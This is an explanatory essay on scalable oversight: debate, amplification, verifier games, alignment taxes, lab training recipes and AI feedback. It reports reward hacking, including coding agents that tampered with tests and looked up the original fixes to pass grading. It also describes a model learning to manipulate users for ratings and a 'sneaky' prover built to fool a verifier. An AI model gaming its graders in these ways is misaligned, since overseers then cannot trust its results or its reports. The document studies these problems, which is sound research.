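# Cost and competitiveness as obstacles to adopting scalable oversight

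## Oversight schemes and the costs that decide their use

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably or affordably check unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem more narrowly as overseeing AI systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

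Researchers have proposed several schemes for scalable oversight, many of them while working at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The schemes need extra computation, human time or both, and some may leave the model weaker than ordinary training would. Sceptics conclude that frontier labs will never use them in training.

### How scores train a model, and where human scoring runs out

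A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it more often behaves in ways that scored well. The grader can be a person, a program or another model, and one complete attempt is called a *rollout*. The model learns whatever the grader rewards, including behavior rewarded by mistake. If a grader gives full marks to code that only looks finished, the model learns to produce more of it.

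*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a score can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drove well. Neither can promptly and reliably score economic policymaking or the security management of a large computer network. Someone could wait several years and look at economic growth, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. Developers therefore use a proxy they can measure now, and the model may learn to satisfy the proxy rather than achieve the intended goal. The paper's example is a system rewarded for user-reported satisfaction, which might learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

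Even where people can judge the work, they are slow and expensive. Developers usually save much of this human time through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a sample of outputs, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict their judgments and score everything else. This doesn't correct errors in the judgments themselves, since a reward model that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

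The volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece of it is beyond an expert's understanding. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, citing reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

### Three proposals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short arguments to a weaker judge. The judge picks a winner, and that verdict is the training reward. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the way to win.

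Christiano and colleagues proposed *amplification*, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Each round starts from a better model, so if hard questions can be split into easier ones, the model should eventually answer questions that the person could not.

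In a *verifier game*, a prover model learns to write solutions that a separate verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried one at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their prover earned reward for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepted or, when playing a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution.

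The concern that oversight schemes require more computation or weaken performance began with the researchers who developed them. Irving and colleagues wrote that a model might need more capacity to play the debate game than to know the answer directly. If so, debate would produce weaker systems and developers would be less likely to use it. Christiano and colleagues found that their method used about twice the computation per question in toy experiments. Kirchner and colleagues found that their prover was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, and called the difference a "legibility tax".

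### The alignment tax

That phrase adapts a more general one, the *alignment tax*, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system (roughly, one that does what its developers and users intend) compared with an unaligned alternative. Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, divided it into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability relative to the unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the researcher time, compute and pay for human labellers that the developer spends on alignment. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release.

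Leike gave rough estimates of development cost and time for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Developing it cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing its base model, GPT-3. Collecting data, training and testing took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its code and data. Most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be a smaller share of the total cost for a larger, more expensive model. Leike did not think that trend could simply continue, because at some point more capable models need new evaluation methods, and the infrastructure for those was still being built.

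Two earlier writers started from competition between AI projects. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls a system *performance-competitive* if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, *cost-competitive* if it costs no more to build or run, and *date-competitive* if it is ready no later, or not much later. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers *training competitiveness*, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and *performance competitiveness*, which is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

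The three vocabularies mostly line up:

| What the lab gives up | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability of the finished model | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Money, compute and staff time in development | Development tax | Cost (of building) | Training |
| Calendar time before release | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training |
| Extra compute whenever the model runs | Performance tax, restated as compute | Cost (of running) | No separate heading |

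Leike and Hubinger differ in the bottom row. Leike prefers to measure lost ability by the extra compute needed to recover it, which treats a performance problem as a running cost. Hubinger's training competitiveness combines money and time, which makes sense if the goal is a lead over rivals, since a lab can lose its lead by running short of either.

Separating money from time is useful because their relative importance depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first sufficiently capable system improves itself so fast that its owner wins outright. In that world, a project whose system is twice as good at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days late. If AI instead takes over the economy over decades, such a delay hardly matters, and cost and performance decide nearly everything. Kokotajlo's "hot take" rated amplification as decent on date and worse on cost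 and performance.

The tax can also be negative, meaning the alignment method makes the system more useful and the lab gains by adopting it. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because a raw pretrained model isn't trained to be helpful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a similar finding that models below about 10 billion parameters lost some capability from alignment training, while large ones did not. These results concern ordinary human-feedback training, so they are weak evidence about debate or amplification, but they show that an alignment method need not reduce performance.

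### A bounded cost and a ceiling

An oversight scheme can impose a "tax" by needing 10% more compute or by stopping a model from ever doing certain things, but these two kinds of tax are very different.

Suppose an aligned model does worse on some task, but sampling two answers and keeping the better one restores its score. By Leike's measure that is a 100% tax, because the lab pays for twice the compute. If the model instead needs four samples on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts all four samples as extra, including the one the lab would have paid for anyway.) In both cases the lab can calculate the added cost and decide whether to pay it.

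The conversion fails if no amount of compute closes the gap. Hubinger gives an example for amplification, in which a model learns to imitate people splitting a task into parts. If some hard tasks need flashes of insight that people cannot reproduce this way, the model will not do those tasks. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar danger in debate. If the argument for the better answer depends on concepts the judge cannot follow, that answer loses and the model learns not to give it. In *The theory-practice gap*, Shlegeris calls the system that an alignment scheme must keep up with the "unaligned benchmark". A scheme with such a limit falls short of that benchmark however much compute it uses, and the shortfall may widen as models improve.

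Bounded costs, by contrast, can shrink or turn out not to matter. Three arguments to that effect recur.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a lab could limit the cost of safety by spending heavily only on its riskiest actions. This responds to the objection that rivals will undercut any lab that pays heavily for safety, which assumes that the lab pays on every action. If only 0.1% of actions carry catastrophic risk and the lab spends 100 times as much on those, its total cost rises by roughly 10%. The post is mostly about expensive, heavily vetted agents doing dangerous jobs. The arithmetic applies less well to training, where a bad habit rewarded on a routine task may reappear on an important one.

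How much an alignment tax matters also depends on the size of the cost it applies to. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research for each new generation of models. If the untaxed compute for that work is 1% of the cost of developing the next model, even a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. These systems also don't have to win customers, so a weaker or slower model might be acceptable for this work even if it couldn't be sold as a product.

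Oversight schemes also differ in how long a lab must keep paying for them. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes problems that stay solved, as error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, from problems like computer security, where defenders must keep spending because the underlying technology keeps changing. Many problems are a mixture, with a period of high spending followed by a small permanent cost. A debate scheme might fit this pattern if most of the expense lay in getting it to work once, but the cost would recur if it needed fresh human judges for every new model.

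### Oversight as a budget

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers a case in which a person could understand any of an AI's actions after enough investigation, but the AI takes far too many for anyone to investigate them all. A developer therefore has to set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central to scalable oversight than the one usually described, in which the AI is so far beyond people that they could never understand its actions.

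Suppose a lab has 10,000 hours of expert time for a training run with a million rollouts, which allows only 36 seconds per rollout. If judging one code change properly takes half an hour, the experts can judge 20,000 of them, or 2%, and the lab must score the rest some other way. If a tool that points out likely flaws lets an expert reach an equally reliable verdict in three minutes, the same 10,000 hours cover 200,000 judgments. Such a tool is valuable even when experts could judge each change without it.

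On this view, a scheme is good if it gives better oversight for the same money or the same oversight for less. A lab should therefore compare it with other ways of getting the same reliability. Debate looks expensive next to a reward model that scores an answer in a fraction of a second, but it might look cheap if the same reliability would otherwise require a panel of specialists.

It is uncertain how many judgments a lab needs. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each score, so the best strategy could be to collect far fewer scores and spend much more on each. Expensive oversight would then be easier to afford than current practice suggests. Even a process that produces enough judgments for the money may produce them too late, which leaves agents idle while they wait for approval and makes training less effective because the scores describe an older version of the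 model.

Shlegeris acknowledges that the budget view has a limit. Some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up a project's entire funds, which would make checking them impossible in practice. The view fits best with systems not much smarter than people, and Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from those.

### The sceptical argument

With these distinctions in hand, the case against scalable oversight as a practical safety measure runs as follows:

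1. Frontier labs compete, so a lab that accepts a costlier, later or weaker model loses ground to one that does not.
2. Scalable oversight schemes make training more expensive, the model weaker, or both.
3. Cheaper methods do well enough on the things that labs measure.
4. Labs therefore leave the schemes unused.
5. Research on the schemes therefore does not reduce the risk from the models that labs actually build.

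On step 1, Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though the products also differed in other ways. A monopolist would face some of the same pressure, since customers pay less for a weaker model and every month of delay is a month without sales. Step 1 bears mainly on requiring every lab to accept the tax, which is a separate remedy from reducing it.

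Step 2 is an empirical claim about each scheme. Assessing it requires considering whether the scheme's tax could be negative and what the scheme replaces.

The argument depends largely on the words "that labs measure" in step 3. If poor grading causes failures that a lab can see, such as bugs that customers report, the lab has a commercial reason to buy better oversight and may well do so without prompting from safety researchers. If the graders miss an error and no later measurement catches it, the cheap method looks fine and the lab has no commercial reason to change. Safety researchers worry most about these undetected errors, which is a reason to doubt that the market alone will deliver scalable oversight.

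On step 4, Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of frontier labs using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim covers only the public record, and labs do not publish full accounts of how they train. It also depends on what counts as such a protocol. Full debate clearly does, while a model that grades another model's work is harder to classify. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of safeguards for AI agents, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and any ranking of oversight methods for production use as premature. A lab might therefore be passing over debate because nobody has shown that it works well enough, with cost playing little part in the decision.

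Some critics hold nearly the opposite of step 4. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* complains that the field looks mostly like capabilities research, and one commenter on the post predicts that profit-seeking developers will make better-than-human training signals a top priority as soon as they are feasible. Labs can't both refuse ever to use a scheme and be willing to build it anyway. But each claim could be true of a different scheme, or of the same scheme a few years apart, and in the latter case step 5 would not follow from step 4.

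The cases that test these steps are AI feedback, critique models, debate, amplification and verifier training. Each has one of three adoption levels. A method is *used in production training* if it helps train a model that the lab releases or relies on itself. It is *used only in data collection or review* if it helps people write labels or inspect finished work but does not itself supply the training signal. It is *used only in research* if it has not gone beyond experiments. Each level reflects the furthest use that a lab has disclosed, so actual use may be higher.

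## What frontier labs say they train with

An oversight scheme has to fit into labs' existing training or replace part of it, so its cost depends on how labs train. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages. Pre-training on large amounts of web text gives the model its general knowledge. Mid-training uses higher-quality text and examples of step-by-step reasoning, and it overlaps with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete worked solutions. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, graders score rollouts.

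Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) traces how the later stages of training grew. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to imitate human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. By 2024, developers had added rewards that a program can verify. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the process. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

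### One recipe in detail

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes such a recipe in enough detail to follow step by step. Lambert doesn't place Microsoft at the frontier, though Microsoft reports that the model matches Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks.

The team trains three specialists from the same mid-trained model. One learns science, mathematics and competitive programming, another software engineering and tool use, and the third learns to be helpful and safe. The team then trains a single model to imitate all three and finishes with a short round of reinforcement learning.

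During reinforcement learning the model attempts each problem up to 128 times. The training algorithm compares each rollout's score with those of the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the score of rollout *i*, and *A*ᵢ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward that rollout's behavior, or away from it if *A*ᵢ is negative. Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each failing attempt gets about −0.6 and each passing attempt gets about +1.7, whether it solved the problem honestly or fooled the grader.

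If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. Microsoft therefore runs 16 attempts at each problem first and drops the problem unless 5% to 80% of them succeed. It applies a similar filter after the full 128 attempts. The real score also includes a term that favors reasoning in English and, for much of training, a penalty for length.

### Programs, reward models and language-model judges

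Programs do much of the grading. For mathematics, Microsoft uses algebra software or a language model to compare the model's final answer with a known one. For competitive programming, it runs the model's code against test cases. Software engineering tasks come from changes that people made to public code. The model's change must pass the tests that the human change fixed, without breaking tests that already passed.

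Such a test is cheap to run but expensive to build. Microsoft began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and kept 4.87 million after its first filters. An AI agent then tried to build a working environment for each one, and only 265,617 passed all the checks.

The need for a checkable answer also changes the problems a model trains on. A third of the problems in Microsoft's science and mathematics dataset were originally proof problems. The team rewrote them as questions with a final answer and dropped those it couldn't convert. The grader can then score the answer without judging the argument, the part that would need better oversight. DeepSeek has taken the harder approach of training a verifier to judge proofs.

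Where a program can't do the grading, Microsoft uses a reward model or language-model judges. It trained the reward model only on human annotators' scores, which run from 1 to 5. The judges usually work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the task. For instruction-following tasks, the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the system averages several passes. In some tool-use tasks, the judge splits the job into sub-tasks and grades each one.

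Microsoft says it uses these judges for speed, because the team can rewrite a prompt without collecting new human data and retraining the reward model. But rubrics push the model toward longer answers with more stylistic flourishes, which the team offsets with the reward model and explicit length limits. The team found program-based rewards less prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

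Grading by program could also be gamed. A language model screened the rollouts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. They found that coding agents had looked up the original fix online, retrieved it from the project's history and tampered with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored altered test files before grading. The screening is a modest version of what scalable oversight is supposed to do, because a model chooses which rollouts people spend their limited time reviewing.

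Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, faced a different grading problem with Beam, which it trained to finish tasks in fewer *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), the company's chief technology officer warned that a model under a naive token penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up is the shortest answer. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning. A model that stops solving tasks fails visibly on every benchmark, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix this kind of grading failure.

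### How large reinforcement learning has become

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. Lambert, who reproduces these estimates, also compares the two stages for three named models, in hours of work by a single processor (GPU):

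| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Reflection's Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimated) | About 0.44 million | About 400% (estimated) |

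The chips differ between models, and GPU-hours don't measure how busy each chip is. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts, which uses the chips less fully, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of the hours.

Even so, the shift changes the size of an alignment tax. An oversight scheme that doubled the compute used for reinforcement learning would have raised R1's total GPU-hours in the table by about 5%. The increase would be at least 63% for Beam and about 80% for Inkling 2 Small. A scheme that would have added little to the total when reinforcement learning was a small part of training could now be one of the largest items in the compute budget.

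The same shift makes good grading more valuable. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training and more reinforcement learning, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. If most of the improvement comes from post-training, a more accurate grader might improve capability enough to justify its expense, and a less accurate one reduces capability more than it once did.

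Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs took a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. For Beam, Marshall reports that Reflection ran more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, and about 1.3 billion *sandboxes*, the isolated environments in which the model practices, once evaluations and experiments are included. A lab that wanted to try debate would have to fit it in among these experiments long before paying for a full run.

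### What it would take for people to judge every rollout

If a person spent five minutes judging each of Beam's 100 million rollouts, the judging would take about 8.3 million hours, or roughly 4,200 working years at 2,000 hours a year. Finishing within the same four weeks would require about 52,000 people working full time. The judging would take more person-hours than the run used GPU-hours, and an hour of a skilled reviewer's time generally costs far more than an hour on a GPU.

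Five minutes is also an optimistic estimate for reviewing the tasks that most need checking. Microsoft measured a million rollouts from one day of a production run, and Lambert reproduces the results. The median rollout took two minutes and one turn for instruction following, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. A reviewer with five minutes for the median software engineering rollout would have just over a second per turn.

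Reviewers would also have to be quick, because Microsoft AI discards any rollout from a version of the model more than 40 training steps old. The training run could not use even an accurate human verdict if it arrived after the rollout was discarded.

This rules out having people score every rollout, but no lab needs to do that. Reviewing a random 0.1% of the rollouts would take about 8,300 hours, or about 52 people working for the four weeks. People could also work on the test or rubric for each problem instead of reviewing rollouts. At 128 rollouts per problem, which is Microsoft's figure and not necessarily Reflection's, 100 million rollouts correspond to about 780,000 problems. Spending five minutes on each problem would take about 65,000 hours, or 33 working years, and people could do this before training starts.

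Roughly, people now supply preference scores, example problems and some of the criteria, and programs and models apply them at a volume no workforce could match. Labs have to extend human judgment by machine in any case, so the relevant cost of debate or a trained verifier is the extra cost over a single language-model judge.

The relative increase in compute depends heavily on the task. If a more elaborate model-run check took five minutes of machine time, it would more than triple the time spent on a two-minute rollout but add only about 5% to a 93-minute one. These durations are a rough guide to compute, since agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, and a thorough check of a long rollout might take more than five minutes. But as long tasks become more common, elaborate model grading could add proportionally less compute, while human grading becomes infeasible.

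### What the labs disclose

The best-documented training recipes come from companies that trail the leaders. OpenAI publishes much less about how it trains. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GPT-5.6's training data and methods as undisclosed and calls this OpenAI's usual practice. It also reports that reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning that led to successful output. This leaves open who or what judged the output successful, and that judgment is the hard part when the output is an essay or a research plan.

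OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on the model's data and training and about 28 pages on how well people and other models can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI also says that Astra's alignment improvements extend to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could equally mean a better rubric, more human labels or a newly trained critic.

Disclosure rules have so far focused on matters other than how training is supervised. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), produced under the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data. Readers can't tell from an inventory of data whether a program, a person or a pair of debating models scored the rollouts.

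| Model | What the developer has described about grading | What that reveals about oversight schemes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | Programs, a reward model trained on human scores, and language-model judges with rubrics | Models critique and rewrite training tasks, and a model flags rollouts for human review. The graders do not include debate |
| Beam (Reflection AI, as reported by Marshall) | Rewards for results, with a penalty for unnecessary tokens | Little, since the account mainly concerns scale and efficiency |
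| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Rewards for reasoning that leads to successful output | Little, since the methods are undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Improved grading during reinforcement learning | Little, since many different changes would fit the description |

Microsoft's use of critique belongs to the middle adoption level. Models comment on draft tasks and improve them before training begins, so their critiques affect the training data but not the reward. Microsoft also uses language-model judges to supply the reward, so AI feedback is part of its production training. Other labs have described methods closer to the scalable oversight proposals. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and the Chinese lab Moonshot has used a model's own critiques to reward it.

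### Two statements about adoption

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no production use is documented. That seems to conflict with what Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, told the 80,000 Hours podcast two months earlier. When asked for a rough guess at how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence, Irving named character training (teaching the model good dispositions), a lot of monitoring, and "some version of scalable oversight".

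Most of the conflict arises because each side counts different things as scalable oversight. Irving described it as environments and training procedures in which models supervise themselves, so that supervision keeps up as the models get stronger. On the podcast, Irving gave Constitutional AI and amplification as examples. By that definition, a language model that grades another model's work is already an early form of scalable oversight.

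Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of scalable oversight. The first, from 2016, is the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align a model's training, and the second, from Anthropic in 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform people. Their claim about production, however, refers to "protocols", and the progress they cite is a 2024 study of debate by Kenton and colleagues. The claim holds only if "protocol" is defined narrowly. Anthropic has said publicly that it trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, so anyone who counts that as a scalable oversight protocol has a documented case of one used in production. Microsoft's screening of rollouts, in which people check the ones a model flags, would also fit the 2016 definition fairly well.

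The two statements are compatible if "protocol" means debate, amplification or a verifier game, because labs can rely on models to supervise models without having two of them argue before a judge. Step 4 of the sceptical argument, that labs don't use the schemes, is therefore wrong about AI feedback, but nothing in the public record contradicts it on full debate.

The two statements also rest on different kinds of evidence. Irving was guessing at plans, which can include methods that a lab intends to use only on later models. Irving was more tentative about current practice, believing but not knowing that labs train against models' self-critique, in which a model sees the result of a task and judges it. Irving expects this to stop working eventually on tasks that are hard to verify, and said that no method now in use definitely works at scale. So even on the broad definition, labs' adoption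 of the cheap version is weak evidence of whether they would pay for a more reliable one.

The public record doesn't show why debate is missing from labs' accounts of their training. A lab may never have tried debate at scale, or may have tried it and found it too expensive. It may have found that debate gave no better training signal than a single judge with a good rubric. It may also be using debate secretly to protect an advantage over rivals, though this is less likely because announcing it would earn the lab some credit with safety researchers.

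These possibilities have different remedies. Cheaper compute or a rule that binds every lab would help if the obstacle is price, but neither would help if debate doesn't improve the grading. To tell which possibility is true, outsiders would need to know which schemes a lab has tested, how much each cost, and what the lab measured before dropping them.

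## AI feedback in place of human labels

AI feedback consists of scores or comparisons that a model produces in place of human labels. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which relies on it, is the clearest case of an oversight idea that moved from a research paper into production training. Labs had a commercial reason to adopt AI feedback, since a model judges faster and more cheaply than a person. The cost objection to scalable oversight might disappear if AI judgments keep getting cheaper and are also correct, especially about work that people struggle to check.

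### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic's early assistants often gave evasive answers because the crowdworkers who compared their replies had rewarded evasion. After one objectionable question, a model could give canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that would explain its objections instead, without asking people to label any output as harmful. Human guidance about harm came from 16 short principles, called a "constitution", and a few worked examples.

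The researchers started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, which would go along with many harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, about a quarter written by people and the rest by a model. They then instructed it to criticize its own answers and rewrite them to remove the harm. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The model first recommends an app, but in its revised answer it calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The model criticized and revised its answer to each prompt four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

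In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a *feedback model* chose between them according to one of the principles. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability that the feedback model gave each answer, so close calls counted for less than clear ones. They trained a reward model on these AI comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the rest of the process was the same as with human feedback. People therefore still supplied every helpfulness label, while for harm they wrote the principles that the feedback model applied.

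Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favored the AI labels. Anthropic had collected the human labels under instructions that probably encouraged evasion, but told the crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Some of the gain may therefore have come from clearer instructions. Still, being able to change instructions cheaply is a benefit of the method, as it is for Microsoft's language-model judges.

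Models trained with this method for too long became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. The written critiques, the part of the method that looks most like an elaborate oversight scheme, were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced about equally harmless revisions without them. Bai and colleagues still kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

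Constitutional AI reduced Anthropic's development costs and made its product less evasive. This is close to a negative alignment tax, so its adoption is unsurprising.

### From sixteen principles to rubrics

Anthropic has used constitutions to train its Claude models since then. In January 2026 it published a much longer one, which explains why Anthropic wants the behavior it describes. Claude models use the document to write training examples and to rank possible responses.

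OpenAI described *deliberative alignment* in December 2024 and used it to train its o-series reasoning models to follow written safety policies. A model receives a prompt along with the relevant policy and reasons about how the policy applies. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the high-scoring ones. It then trains the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it. During reinforcement learning, the judge again uses the policy to score the model's answers. People write the policies, but they don't write or label the example answers.

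Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how developers expanded their use of AI feedback. They first used models to replace human preference labels, then used the same kind of AI judge to evaluate models. More recently, developers including Microsoft have used judges with rubrics to supply rewards on tasks without checkable answers.

A rubric is roughly a constitution for a single task. A principle about harmlessness applies to any conversation, while a rubric for summarizing a contract might include the question of whether the summary gives the notice period. A model can answer the narrower question more reliably. But someone has to write or check a rubric for each kind of task, which uses up some of the expert time that AI feedback saved.

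### What a label costs

Bai and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of replacing human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly. They tested summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies and harmless replies. For each task, they took existing pairs of answers labeled with human preferences and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label pairs as well. Because models sometimes favor an answer for its position, PaLM 2 L judged each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller model. Human evaluators compared the outputs with each other and with those of a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

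| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: how often evaluators preferred the trained model to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies: how often evaluators preferred the trained model to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: share that evaluators rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Estimated cost per label, for summaries | $0.06 | $0.67 |

The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and evaluators who compared the two trained models directly split about evenly. Some of the gain over the baseline came from longer answers. After a correction for length, the figures for summarization fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels.

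The cost estimate is rough. Lee and colleagues priced the AI label at GPT-4's rates, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. They priced the human label at Google Cloud's rate for classifying text. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller.

AI labels have since become cheaper for the same amount of text. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, lists both that model and Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a far more capable model would produce Lee and colleagues' label for about 2.3 cents, roughly a thirtieth of their price for a human label.

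At Lee and colleagues' prices, labeling the 182,831 comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost about $122,000 with people and $11,000 with a model. Both sums are small in a frontier lab's budget, so speed is a more plausible reason than cost for the switch to AI labels. Bai and colleagues name shorter iteration time as one of their motives.

AI feedback becomes expensive when the judge has to run on every rollout. Lee and colleagues tried an early version in which a model rated each output from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same labeller's preferences. But a lab using a live judge has to pay for every attempt, rather than paying once to label a dataset. A judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 28 cents per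 rollout at the prices Willison lists, so judging each of Beam's 100 million rollouts once would cost $28 million. A lab running its own model would pay less than the list price and could use a smaller judge for easy tasks, but at this scale it would have a reason to economize on AI judgment too.

### How accurate the labels need to be

In Lee and colleagues' study, AI labels for summaries matched human preferences 78% of the time. People labelling the same kind of data agree with each other 73–77% of the time, which suggests that the model was about as good as another person. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers measured its accuracy only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

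Training also worked despite many labelling mistakes. When Lee and colleagues used a labeller the same size as the model being trained, its agreement with people fell to 63%, and in more than half of the pairs it chose the answer in the same position even after the order was reversed. Evaluators still preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller. A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of labels, so random mistakes tend to cancel out.

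*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes a common view that a few thousand human labels, or a constitution, already seem roughly good enough. Its author, however, expects that robust alignment will need models that learn more from each label. If the common view is right, labs have little reason to adopt anything more elaborate. The evidence mostly supports that view for summaries and polite refusals.

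Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, however. If a judge reliably rates confident answers above correct ones, the model in training learns to sound confident, and more labels strengthen the habit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes something like this in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which seemed very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", whether or not the user wanted it. This is one writer's impression and doesn't establish that AI grading caused the behavior.

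Recent tests also suggest that a judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Bavaresco (2025) found that language models evaluate some tasks reliably, but that their reliability varies with the property being judged and the expertise of the people they are meant to match. *IDEAlign (2026)* compared automated ways of judging how similar two ideas are in educational material. A language-model judge did better than the other methods but worse than experts, and the paper recommends it for triage rather than as a replacement for human review.

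### Judging research proposals

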